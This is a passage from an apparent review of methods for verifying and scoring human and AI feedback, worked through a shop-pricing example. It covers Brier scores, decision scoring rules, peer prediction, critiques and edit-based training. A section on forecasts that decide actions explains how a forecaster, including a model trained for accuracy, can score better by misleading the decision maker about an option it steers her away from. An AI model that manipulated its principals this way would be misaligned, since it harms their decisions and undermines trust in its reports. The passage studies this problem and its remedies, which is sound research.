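He describes two ways round it. One is to assume that the case would have stayed the same. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on can reasonably assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. A shop is much less stable than a room, because seasons change and competitors react. The other way is to give up on the single shop and estimate the average effect over many:

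$$\mathbb{E}[Y_t - Y_c] = \mathbb{E}[Y_t] - \mathbb{E}[Y_c]$$

The two averages on the right can come from different shops. If profit rises in 70% of the shops that raise prices and in 55% of similar shops that don't, the average effect is 15 percentage points.

That average doesn't determine how many shops the advice helps or harms. The advice might help 15% of them and harm none, or help 45% and harm 30%, and the two observed percentages would be the same in both cases.

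Among the shops whose profit rose after they followed the advice, between 36% and 79% would have seen a rise anyway. An owner who rates the advice 6 out of 7 in hindsight because profit went up may therefore be crediting it for the effect of a good season.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the owner follows the advice and profit rises, the 70% forecast scores $(1 - 0.7)^2 = 0.09$. If profit doesn't rise, it scores 0.49.

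The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25. One shop's result isn't enough to show that difference, because if its profit rises, an overconfident 95% forecast scores 0.0025 and looks far better than the correct 70%. Over several hundred shops, the better forecaster will almost certainly have the lower average score.

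A forecast for the option the owner doesn't choose gets no score. Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, judge advice that a shop owner raise her prices. Both give a 70% chance of higher profit if she does, but if she doesn't, Ana gives 55% and Ben gives 90%. Ana therefore thinks the advice helps, while Ben thinks it does harm. If the owner follows it and profit rises, both score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Their scores will still be identical after 10,000 shops have followed the same advice.

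### Random assignment

Telling Ana and Ben apart requires some shops to leave their prices alone. If owners choose for themselves, those who raise prices may differ from those who don't, for example by having more loyal customers. Flipping a coin for each shop to decide whether it raises prices makes the two groups alike on average.

Ben would expect profit to rise in 18 of every 20 shops that leave their prices alone, and Ana would expect 11. Even 20 such shops would usually show which of them is closer. Showing that the advice works at all takes more. By convention, a trial should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of shops needed in each group is then about

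$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.70 \times 0.30\big]}{(0.70 - 0.55)^2} \approx 160$$

A slightly different version of the formula gives 163. So the trial needs about 320 shops and three months, and 160 of the owners must agree to leave their prices alone even though Ana thinks they would do better to raise them.

All this tests only one piece of advice, and a developer can't run a trial for every question an assistant answers. The developer could instead pool questions. For example, they could collect every case in which evaluators predicted a gain of about 15 points, whatever the subject, randomly assign people to receive the advice or not, and see whether the average gain is about 15 points. This would check the evaluators' forecasts in general but wouldn't show which individual forecasts were wrong.

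### When the forecast decides the action

So far the forecasts have not influenced what the owner does. In practice she would use them to decide, which gives a forecaster who wants a good score a reason to mislead her. The forecaster could be a paid expert or a model rewarded for accuracy during training.

Othman and Sandholm pointed this out in 2010 with an example that Hudson retells in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). Adapted to the owner's case, suppose that raising prices has a 50% chance of success and leaving them alone has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, she raises her prices and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that raising prices has a 20% chance, she leaves them alone, which halves her chance of success. Only the honest 25% forecast is then scored, so the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.19 and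 the false 20% is never tested. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this problem when there is one forecaster and the owner always takes the option with the best forecast.

A forecaster can also have an incentive to steer the decision towards an option whose previous forecast she can correct. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. It pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast, which gave solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she did not change the wind forecast. If she reports her true forecast for solar but falsely claims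 that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar. She then earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and the company has made the worse investment.

The remedy that Chen and colleagues analyse is a decision scoring rule, a score that takes account of how the decision maker chose the action. The owner picks her action at random, with probability $R(a)$ for action $a$, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action she took. If she raises her prices with probability 0.9, a score in that case is divided by 0.9. If she ends up leaving them alone, the score is divided by 0.1, so this rare case counts ten times as much. With $B_a$ for the ordinary Brier score of the forecast for action $a$, the expected total is

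$$\sum_a R(a)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[B_a]}{R(a)} = \sum_a \mathbb{E}[B_a]$$

Because the probabilities cancel, the forecaster can expect the same score as if the owner had tried both actions, and gains nothing from steering her towards one of them. If the true chances are 70% and 55%, Ana's expected score is 0.46 and Ben's is 0.58. Chen and colleagues compare the rule to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each test. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for proportionally more.

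This scheme requires every action to have some chance of being taken, because forecasters have no reason to be accurate about an action that can't happen. The chance can be tiny, but the scores then vary widely. If the owner leaves her prices alone 1% of the time, Ana's 55% forecast scores 20 in the roughly one shop in 180 where this happens and profit rises. The developer would need a huge number of shops to average this out. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a bad action at random and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. Few owners would accept a 1% chance of closing the shop to give a forecaster a reason to be accurate, though a 1% chance of not raising prices is easy to accept.

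Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used scores of this type to train simulated agents that each had their own part of the relevant information. The agents learned to solve the decision problem. Random choices do little harm in a simulation, so this is only weak evidence about how the scores would work in shops.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding the randomness by asking for forecasts of something observable that stands in for the consequences of each action. For the owner, this might be the profit of a similar shop that didn't change its prices, though the check becomes less reliable the more the two shops differ.

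Another way is to give the adviser a share in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider an adviser who recommends an action to a client and predicts its outcome. Paying for accuracy alone makes the adviser recommend whatever is easiest to predict, even if that means choosing a certain failure over a promising gamble. A share fixes this because its value rises with the client's success. Suppose a share pays $100 if the client's profit rises, and the client offers shares at many prices. An adviser who believes there is a 70% chance of this will buy the shares that cost less than $70, which reveals the forecast.

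Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a scheme can reward honesty about the recommended action's expected value, but not about other features of its outcome, such as how risky it is. The 55% still gets no score. But Ben would now recommend leaving prices alone, where he thinks a share is worth $90, which would at least reveal that he disagrees with Ana. Hudson objects that the owner must put a value on every outcome, which is often difficult. In the shop, valuing higher profit at $100 would reward advice that raises profit but drives away the owner's regular customers, even if she would rather keep them.

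Hudson's own solution is to have two forecasters compete, with each receiving their own accuracy score minus the other's. Steering the owner towards a predictable action would improve both accuracy scores equally, so neither forecaster would gain. The owner takes the more favourable forecast for each action, then chooses the action that looks best. A forecaster who exaggerates how good an action is will score worse than an honest rival when she takes it. Hudson proves that in equilibrium she always takes the best action, without choosing at random. In experiments in a toy environment, training a model on this score also removed manipulative behaviour it had already learned.

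The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which is what a developer would want to check. If both believe that leaving prices alone offers a 55% chance when it actually offers 80%, the owner will raise her prices, both will score zero, and nobody will discover the mistake. Competition removes a motive for lying, but it doesn't reveal an error that both forecasters share.

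### Ratings and comparisons

Since no later event can contradict a rating or a comparison, developers have to check the evaluator's judgement against something else.

One check is to have an evaluator rate the same item twice. An evaluator who rates a piece of advice 5 out of 7 on Monday and 2 on Friday is unreliable, unless something relevant happened in between. Ratings of 5 on both days would be consistent but could still be wrong.

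People collecting feedback can also mix in questions with known answers, such as what a $3 coffee costs after a 10% price rise. The answer is $3.30, so an evaluator who prefers "$3.10" is careless or can't do the calculation. These questions are good for finding evaluators who click without reading, but doing well on them is weak evidence of good judgement on pricing questions whose right answer is unknown.

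The most common check is agreement with other evaluators. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) uses agreement as a substitute for the truth. Four annotators with long experience in data science and visualisation compared examples, and the researchers combined their preferences into one ranking. They measured how closely the annotators agreed on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). They then chose the judge whose rankings best matched the combined human ranking and called it the "pseudo ground-truth". The name is fair because the procedure finds the judge most like these four people without testing whether they were right.

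Agreement between evaluators can be poor evidence that they are right. If Ana and Ben each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. They would agree just as often if each were right only 20% of the time. Two evaluators who share a false belief about small shops might agree every time, and so look better than two careful evaluators who make unrelated mistakes.

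### Paying for honest answers

Evaluators might also give answers they don't believe, because honest ones take more effort. Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes meant to prevent this when nobody can check the truth. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the basic idea of treating each evaluator's report as a forecast of what another evaluator will report.

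For example, suppose that half of all answers are good and that evaluators judge an answer correctly 80% of the time. If Ana thinks an answer is good, there is a 68% chance that Ben will too. The system therefore treats her thumbs-up as a 68% forecast that Ben will give a thumbs-up, and her thumbs-down as a 32% forecast. It then scores that forecast against Ben's actual rating. If Ben is honest and Ana likes the answer, her expected Brier score is 0.22 for a thumbs-up and 0.35 for a thumbs-down. Lower Brier scores are better, so she does better by rating the answer honestly.

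This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie. There can be other equilibria. If Ana and Ben both give every answer a thumbs-up without reading it, each scores 0.10, compared with 0.22 for honest work, and lower scores are better. Later designs try to give honesty a better score than this kind of collusion. But even a perfect scheme would only get evaluators to report what they think, and Ana and Ben can sincerely make the same mistake.

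In the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They score higher for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Suppose 30% of evaluators think higher prices would hurt the shop, but the typical prediction was 10%. That answer scores $\log(0.30/0.10) = 1.10$, and the opposite answer scores $\log(0.70/0.90) = -0.25$. People also score higher for predicting the others' answers accurately. The scheme relies on people's tendency to expect their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be. Each person should therefore expect their sincere answer to be the surprisingly common one.

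A related rule treats the surprisingly common answer as correct, even when most people disagree. This works well if the 30% know about the cheaper shop across the street, but if they only share a superstition about prices, the rule may favor an answer based on that superstition.

Lehmann (2024) reviews these methods and concludes that they need more testing with real people. Most of them are so complex that researchers can't easily explain them to participants. This weakens the incentive to be honest, because annotators who don't understand why honesty pays have to take it on trust.

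*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) applies the idea more directly to AI training. It presents a method for collecting more reliable training data from crowds, with less checking by experts. It warns that paying for effort may disadvantage people who have little time or don't know the task well.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) replaces the human evaluators with language models. One model, the expert, predicts another model's answer to a question. The model under evaluation is scored on how much its answer improves that prediction. If the expert's probability for the other model's answer goes from 20% to 40%, the gain is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The expert can be weaker than the models it helps to evaluate, which would be useful if people can no longer judge the answers themselves. The method relies on honest, informative answers being better predictors of other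 answers. If models have learned the same misconception from similar training data, an answer that repeats it could also be a good predictor.

### Edits

Both versions of an edited text are available, so a developer can check the edit by showing them to new evaluators in random order, without revealing which is which, and asking which they prefer. The comparison has to be blind because people may favour a text they know has been corrected. If the edit made no difference, about half of the evaluators would choose each version, and the chance of 15 or more out of 20 choosing the edited one would be 2%.

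This check takes hours instead of months and is most useful for faults that are visible on the page, such as a confusing sentence. It works less well when the person who made the edit knew more than the new evaluators. The shop owner limited the price rise to coffee because the cheaper shop across the street sells everything else the owner does. Evaluators who haven't heard about that shop might prefer the original advice, and the blind comparison would count against a good edit. The developer can give them the missing facts if the owner mentioned them.

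Even a unanimous preference for the edited text wouldn't show that it leads to higher profit. To test that, the developer would have to randomly assign shops to receive either the original or the edited advice. Because the two texts share most of their content, the difference in outcomes is likely to be small. If the edit raised the chance of higher profit from 65% to 70%, the test would need about 1,400 shops for each version by the formula used above, which is too much trouble for most edits.

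### Critiques

A critique often contains a claim that somebody can check straight away. The owner can cross the street and see whether the cheaper shop exists and sells coffee. In some tasks a program can do the checking. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) included sums of two six-digit numbers, where a critique names a wrong digit and the value it should have. The researchers' code could check whether each critique was right.

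For ordinary text there is no such program, and it is hard to distinguish a good critique of a bad answer from a misleading critique of a good one. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write summaries of some aspect of a story or article, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, along with a critique that would expose the flaw. Other people then looked for as many faults as they could find, some alone and some with eight critiques written by a model. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques.

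A test like this also has to count false alarms, since someone who objected to every sentence would find every planted flaw. The people who had planted the flaws judged valid 73% of the critiques that evaluators wrote alone and 71% of those they wrote with help. So the model's critiques helped evaluators find more real flaws without noticeably increasing the share of false alarms. But even with help, evaluators missed more than half of the planted flaws, so an answer with no critiques may still have serious faults.

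The experiment also shows how much a rating depends on what the evaluator notices. People working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the model's own summaries and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. With help, people found something to criticise in 78% of the same summaries and rated them 4.9 on average.

Planted errors may differ from the ones that models make by themselves, so *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI study, used two sets of faulty code. In one, contractors had inserted bugs into a model's answers. The other contained the model's own mistakes, which evaluators had described when they gave the answers low scores. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder to find, but they weren't typical of the model's mistakes. People had already caught all of the model's own bugs in the second set, so these were probably easier to find than the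 ones people miss. Researchers can't use either set to estimate how many of the model's own bugs go unnoticed.

Errors of business judgement are also difficult to plant in the advice, because the developer would have to know which advice would lower profit. The developer can still insert a wrong sum or a false statement about the cheaper shop, because the truth about those is known.

Another test of a critique is whether following it improves the answer. Evaluators can compare the original answer with a model's revision based on the critique, but the revision might be better simply because it is a second attempt. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared revisions based on a critique with revisions that the same model made without one.

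With large models, revisions made with and without a critique were both clearly better than the original. Critique-based revisions seemed to beat the others only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it judged most helpful. Letting the model write several revisions without a critique and keep the best appeared to work at least as well. The results were noisy and came from older models, but the design of the comparison still matters. If the developers had tested only critique-based revisions, they might have credited the critiques with improvements that came from trying again.

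A revision test still depends on people's opinion of the revised text. The owner can confirm that the cheaper shop exists, and evaluators can agree that advice which mentions it is better. But she may never see the outcome needed to tell whether ignoring that shop would have reduced her profit.

### The checks for each format

| Format | What people can check | How soon | What stays unverifiable |
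|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Consistency on repeated items, accuracy on items with known answers, agreement with others | Hours or days | Whether 5 out of 7 is the right score when nobody knows the answer |
| Comparison | The same as for ratings; with random assignment, which answer has better results on average | Hours or days; months for a trial | Which answer would have been better for this shop |
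| Outcome prediction | The forecast for the action she took; with random assignment, forecasts for both actions across many shops | When the outcome arrives, here three months | The forecast for the action she didn't take |
| Hindsight feedback | Whether profit really rose | As soon as she gives it | Whether profit would have risen anyway |
| Critique | Its factual claims, how often the evaluator finds planted errors, whether following it improves a revision | Minutes to days | Whether the fault would have changed the outcome, and how many faults everyone missed |
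| Edit | Whether others prefer the edited text in a blind comparison | Hours or days | Whether this shop would have done better with the edited advice than with the original |

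## Experiments with simulated feedback

A computer can restart a simulated world from the same moment and try a different action, whereas the shop owner can live through the same three months only once. Researchers who build such a world usually write its reward function too, so they know the right score for every output. They can use a simulated evaluator, a program or language model that stands in for a person, to give feedback in any format and with any amount of error. After training, they can use the reward function to measure how well the model really does.

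When people give the feedback, it is hard to tell whether poor results come from a weak feedback format or careless evaluators. Researchers who simulate the evaluators can separate the two causes because they set the error rate themselves.

Simulated evaluators don't tire or need to be paid, so these experiments leave out the effort of giving feedback. They usually compare formats on equal numbers of items, but a developer has a fixed number of evaluator hours. Christiano and colleagues reported that each choice took three to five seconds, so 10,000 comparisons would take about 11 hours. If writing a correction took a minute, 10,000 corrections would take 167 hours.

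Simulated errors are simpler than human ones. Researchers usually add random noise, which leaves out biases that all evaluators share, such as the belief that small shops always lose customers when they raise prices. People also misread questions, click the wrong button and judge less carefully late in the day. A language model acting as the evaluator also makes mistakes, but they may differ from people's.

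### Six formats on ten control tasks

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six feedback formats on ten control tasks. In six tasks, an agent moves a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker or a swimmer. One task uses a robot arm, and three involve driving.

For each task, the researchers trained five expert agents on the true reward and kept the best four. They recorded stretches of behaviour, each up to 50 steps long, from copies of the agents saved at different points in training, so the recordings range from clumsy to skilled. Each task had five datasets of 10,000 stretches each. A program produced the feedback as follows.

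| Format | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | It added up the true reward over a stretch, divided the range of totals into ten equal bands and gave a score from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | It preferred the stretch with the higher total, and left out pairs with nearly equal totals |
| Correction | It returned to the start of a stretch, let the experts try from there, and kept the best attempt if it beat the original |
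| Demonstration | It used the same expert attempts without the originals |
| Description | It sorted similar moments into 10,000 groups and gave each group its average true reward |
| Descriptive preference | It preferred whichever of two groups had the higher average reward |

A correction here is equivalent to an edit. A description is a score for a kind of situation, such as "−2 for raising the price of anything the shop across the street also sells". It resembles a critique that applies to many answers at once, but with a number instead of an explanation.

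Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of the six feedback formats. They used squared error for ratings and descriptions, and the Bradley–Terry loss for the other four. Demonstrations have no original to compare with, so the researchers paired them with random behaviour. They then froze each reward model, trained a new agent on its scores and measured the true reward that agent earned.

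With perfect feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best on the swimming task. Other formats matched or beat comparisons in many tasks. On three tasks, some formats produced agents as good as the experts. On others, including the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", every format produced agents much worse than those trained on the true reward.

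The simulated descriptions gave the reward model more precise information than a person easily could. A rating reduces 50 steps to one of ten scores, and the reward model has to infer which steps earned it. A description gives the average true reward for a group of similar steps. With 500,000 steps in 10,000 groups, each description averages about 50 exact rewards. A human evaluator would have to look at an averaged set of joint angles and speeds and give the correct average reward. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

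When the researchers used smaller datasets, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. This test was a little unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the program set the bands and groups using the full dataset and didn't recompute them for the smaller ones.

### Noise, and what makes a reward model useful

The researchers next added noise to the feedback. At a noise level of 0.1, the noise in ratings had a standard deviation of one point on the 10-point scale. For comparisons, the program added noise to the total rewards before picking the winner, so most wrong choices occurred in close pairs. Metz and colleagues note that this may understate human error, since someone who misclicks can get an easy pair wrong. For demonstrations, the program shifted the recorded positions and actions at random without rerunning the simulation, so a noisy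 demonstration could show a movement that the body couldn't make.

Noise made the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons much less accurate, while those trained on descriptions were more stable. It affected the agents' performance less than the reward models' accuracy. With descriptions, noise made a large difference to the agent only on the swimming task, where it performed better than with perfect feedback. Moderate noise sometimes improved other agents too, especially those trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise kept the reward model from giving too much weight to small differences between two almost equally good options. They ran only three seeds at each noise level, so some of these improvements could be due to chance.

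More surprisingly, a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well agents trained with it performed. On a task with a simulated human body, agents came close to expert performance even though their reward models agreed poorly with the true reward. On the ant task, the reward models agreed well with the true reward but the agents did badly. This may be because the researchers checked agreement on behaviour like the recordings, whereas an agent in training tries things that no recording contains. A developer who compares reward models only on held-out feedback could therefore choose one that produces a worse agent.

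### Combining formats, and the help of an expert

To combine the formats, Metz and colleagues put the six reward models' scores on a common scale and averaged them. In a second version, they gave more weight to the models whose predictions were more certain at a given step. The combination matched the best single format on the HalfCheetah running task. On the two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single format, and sometimes worse.

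An earlier trial on the running task suggests that which formats are combined matters more than how many. Every pair of formats without corrections did better than either format alone. Combinations that included corrections, the weakest format in that trial, did worse. The researchers could identify the weakest format because they knew the true reward, but a developer working with human feedback would need another way to find it.

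Corrections and demonstrations also depended on experts that had already learned the task from the true reward, which developers don't have when they collect human feedback. A developer who had such an expert could use it directly. People can often recognise a good backflip without being able to steer a robot through one, so human corrections on these tasks would probably be slower and worse. Corrections are better suited to text, because many people who can spot a bad sentence can also fix it.

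The experts weren't perfect either. The five trained for the walker scored between about 3,100 and 5,900, and a correction can be no better than the best expert's attempt. Ratings and descriptions had no such limit because they came directly from the true reward. Metz and colleagues consider this mismatch the biggest limitation of their method. The experiment therefore makes corrections look easier to get than they would be from people, but it also puts them at a disadvantage compared with descriptions.

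### A language model that edits

No formula gives the true reward of a summary or an email. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) used simulated edits as a substitute. They gave the language model GPT-4 a list of preferences and had it edit an assistant's drafts to match. The list depended on the type of document. It was "bullet points, parallel structure, brief" for summaries of Wikipedia pages and "question answering style, direct, concise" for summaries of film reviews. The assistant saw the document but not the list or the name of the source.

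When the researchers asked GPT-4 to edit a draft, it always made changes, even if the draft already fitted the list of preferences. They therefore had it first check whether the draft did, and edit only if it didn't. Without this check, the simulated user would have penalised drafts that needed no edits.

Because the researchers knew the list, they could estimate how much editing was avoidable. Across 200 summaries, edits to the drafts of an assistant that learned nothing totaled about 48,300 tokens, compared with about 6,600 for an assistant that received the list. In Gao and colleagues' own method, the assistant writes down what each edit suggests about the user's preferences and looks up those notes when a similar document arrives. This reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, without retraining the model.

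The researchers also had three people edit some of the summaries, and told them which preferences to edit for. These people left 77% of the drafts unchanged when the assistant had received the list of preferences, and 60% when it had inferred the preferences from edits. The test shows that people and GPT-4 respond to the list in broadly similar ways, but not whether people's everyday edits follow any such list. The shop owner, for example, may change one email because it is too long and leave a longer one alone because she is busy.

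### What the error bounds for edits depend on

Misra and colleagues used these tasks to test their theory of learning from edits. They proved an error bound for each of the three uses of an edit: as a target text for SFT, as a preference pair for DPO, and as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The error is how far the trained model falls short of the best model, which keeps expected editing low without drifting too far from the starting model.

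The bound for SFT depends on how close an edit comes to the best answer. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest chance that the user turns a draft into the best answer, whatever the draft was. Let $D$ be the distance between the starting model and the best model, from 0 if they give every answer with the same probability to 1 if they have no answers in common. Misra and colleagues show that editing reduces this distance to at most $(1-\gamma)D$. Since SFT imitates the edited texts, its error is at most about

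$$\varepsilon + k\,(1-\gamma)\,D$$

where $k$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of edits grows. If $D$ is 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then $(1-\gamma)D$ is 0.06. If $\gamma$ is only 0.1, it is 0.54, and more edits of the same quality won't reduce it.

DPO has no such remainder, because it only needs each edit to be an improvement. Its guarantee rests on an assumption called the balance equation, which the SFT bound also uses. Write $q(y' \mid x, y)$ for the chance that the user changes draft $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ for the best model. Then

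$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

For example, suppose the best model is four times as likely to write "Raise your coffee prices by 10% next month" as "Raise all your prices by 10% next month". The owner must then be four times as likely to change the second sentence into the first as the first into the second. Misra and colleagues show that, if this holds, pairs of drafts and edits follow the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO assumes.

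The number of edits that is enough for DPO to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to

$$\frac{C}{\beta^2\,\sigma'(V)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

$C$ is large when the edits give little information about the answers a trained model might give, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. $V$ limits how far apart the implied rewards of two answers can be, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. With $V = 5$, dividing by $\sigma'(V)^2$ multiplies the number of edits required by about 23,000. The guarantee is therefore more useful for showing what DPO depends on than for planning a dataset.

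Reinforcement learning on the edit cost doesn't need the balance equation. Its bound depends on how complex the cost function is and how often the starting model already gives the best model's answers. If the best model always gives an answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time, the main term in the data requirement is 100 times larger than if the starting model always gave it. The experiments cover only SFT and DPO.

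All three bounds define the best model by what the user edits. If the owner never notices that an answer ignores the cheaper shop across the street, the bounds don't count that mistake. For long texts, a user also has almost no chance of arriving at exactly the best wording, so the SFT bound is better read as a prediction that SFT will do well when edits are thorough and badly when they are partial.

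### Strong and weak users

To test that prediction, Misra and colleagues used Qwen3 32B, an open-weight language model, to simulate two users with the same hidden preferences. The strong user edits a draft to satisfy every preference. The weak user picks only some of them to satisfy each time, and might fix the tone of an email but leave it too long. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails.

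The table shows the average edit cost over 200 new documents. Edit cost is the number of word changes divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. "Strong" and "weak" refer to the user who made the training edits, but the strong user made all the edits in the tests.

| Training method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
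| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Selection during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The summary results for SFT fit the theory. Thorough edits nearly halved the cost, while partial edits hardly reduced it. DPO did better than SFT with the weak user, as the theory suggests, but this lead is not robust. The SFT result varied by 0.19 across three seeds, more than the 0.10 gap between the two methods. When the researchers used a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the user in the tests, the lead disappeared. The cost was then 0.77 for SFT and 0.78 for DPO.

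With the strong user's summaries, DPO did worse than no training. Its cost of 1.08 means more than one change for every word in the draft. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off any text that repeated 200 characters in a row. Some of DPO's high cost may come from repetition that remained.

In email writing, by contrast, DPO beat SFT whichever user had made the training edits, and also when Llama 3.3 played the user. Thorough edits were therefore not enough to make SFT the better choice. The theory identifies several quantities that matter, but developers can't use it to pick a method because they can't measure most of them in advance.

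The combined loss adds the SFT loss to the DPO loss, with a weight the developer chooses. It was by far the best method for summaries, perhaps because the SFT part kept the model close to text the user had accepted. But with the weak user's emails, it did no better than the base model. Misra and colleagues suggest that their way of choosing the weight may have failed there. They picked the setting that best predicted held-out edits, which may not be the one that leads to the least editing.

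### Choosing among trained models during use

Since no method won everywhere, Misra and colleagues also tried training several models and choosing among them while people (here, the simulated user) used the system. They kept the models trained with SFT, DPO and the combined loss. Each new document goes to one of them, and the system records how much the user edits the result. After trying each model once, it always picks the one with the lowest value of

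$$\frac{C_i}{N_i} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

where $C_i$ is the total edit cost of model $i$ so far, $N_i$ is the number of times the system has used it, and $t$ is the number of the current document. The first term is the model's average cost. The second gives a bonus to models with few trials, because a bad average may be bad luck. With the researchers' setting of $\alpha = 150$, a model with 20 trials by the hundredth document has 72 subtracted from its average cost, while one with 60 trials has 42 subtracted.

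This selection method was not the best in any column of the table, partly because it has to use some documents on worse models, but it was never far behind. Misra and colleagues measured each method's largest gap from the best method across the four settings. The gap was 0.159 for selection, 0.161 for the combined loss, 0.58 for SFT and 0.87 for DPO. The difference between selection and the combined loss is too small to matter.

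Selection is practical because it needs no extra labels and responds to the system's actual users. But it only identifies the model whose output they edit least, so it will favour a model that writes confident but harmful pricing advice if owners leave that advice unchanged.

### Turning critiques into better first attempts

In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the model in training answers a question, receives a critique of up to 200 words and tries again. They judge the training by how good the model's first attempt is afterwards, when it has no critique to read.

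One approach is to reward both attempts and train on the whole exchange. This may teach the model to revise well when it has a critique, but the critique comes after the first attempt, so it can't affect that attempt's reward. The model still learns its first answers from whether they were right or wrong. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, this training gave a first-attempt accuracy of 35%, compared with 37% for ordinary training on one attempt with rewards alone.

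Self-distillation, the first of Song and colleagues' two methods, adjusts how likely the model is to give its revised answer $y_1$ to the original question $x$ without the critique. The update is proportional to

$$\big(R(y_1) - \bar{R}_0\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)$$

where $R(y_1)$ is the reward for the revision, $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts, and the last part is the direction of change that makes $y_1$ more likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and gets two right, and then all eight revisions are right. The average for first attempts is 0.25, so each revision gets a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely. A wrong revision would get −0.25 and become less likely.

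Many reinforcement learning methods would subtract the average reward of the revisions rather than that of the first attempts. In this example the revisions' average is 1, so every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from eight good revisions. Subtracting the first-attempt average worked better in tests on logic puzzles and competition mathematics. Training only on correct revisions also did worse than this method.

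The method omits a correction that would make its updates unbiased. The model wrote the revision after reading a critique, so the revision may be very unlikely as a first attempt. The correction would multiply each update by the revision's probability without the critique, divided by its probability with the critique. This ratio is a product over all the tokens in the answer. If each token is 5% less likely without the critique, a 200-token answer gets a weight of about 0.00004, while a few other answers can get enormous weights. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable without the correction, despite the bias.

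Their other method, critique prediction, uses the SFT loss with the critique as the target text, alongside the usual rewards for both attempts. Song and colleagues argue that this improves the answers because a model learns very little from rewards when it rarely succeeds, but can still learn from a critique of a failed attempt. On a puzzle about finding a route through a grid, for example, the untrained model succeeded only 3.4% of the time. They prove, in a simplified mathematical model of early training, that predicting critiques can teach the AI features of the problem that it would barely learn from rare rewards.

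### The benchmark results and the model behind the critiques

The table shows first-attempt results. Scores are the share of correct answers, except for the two writing benchmarks, which use a scale from 1 to 10. DAPO and DeepMath are the two sets of mathematics problems used for training.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rewards only, one attempt | Rewards for both attempts | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
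|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers and liars | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
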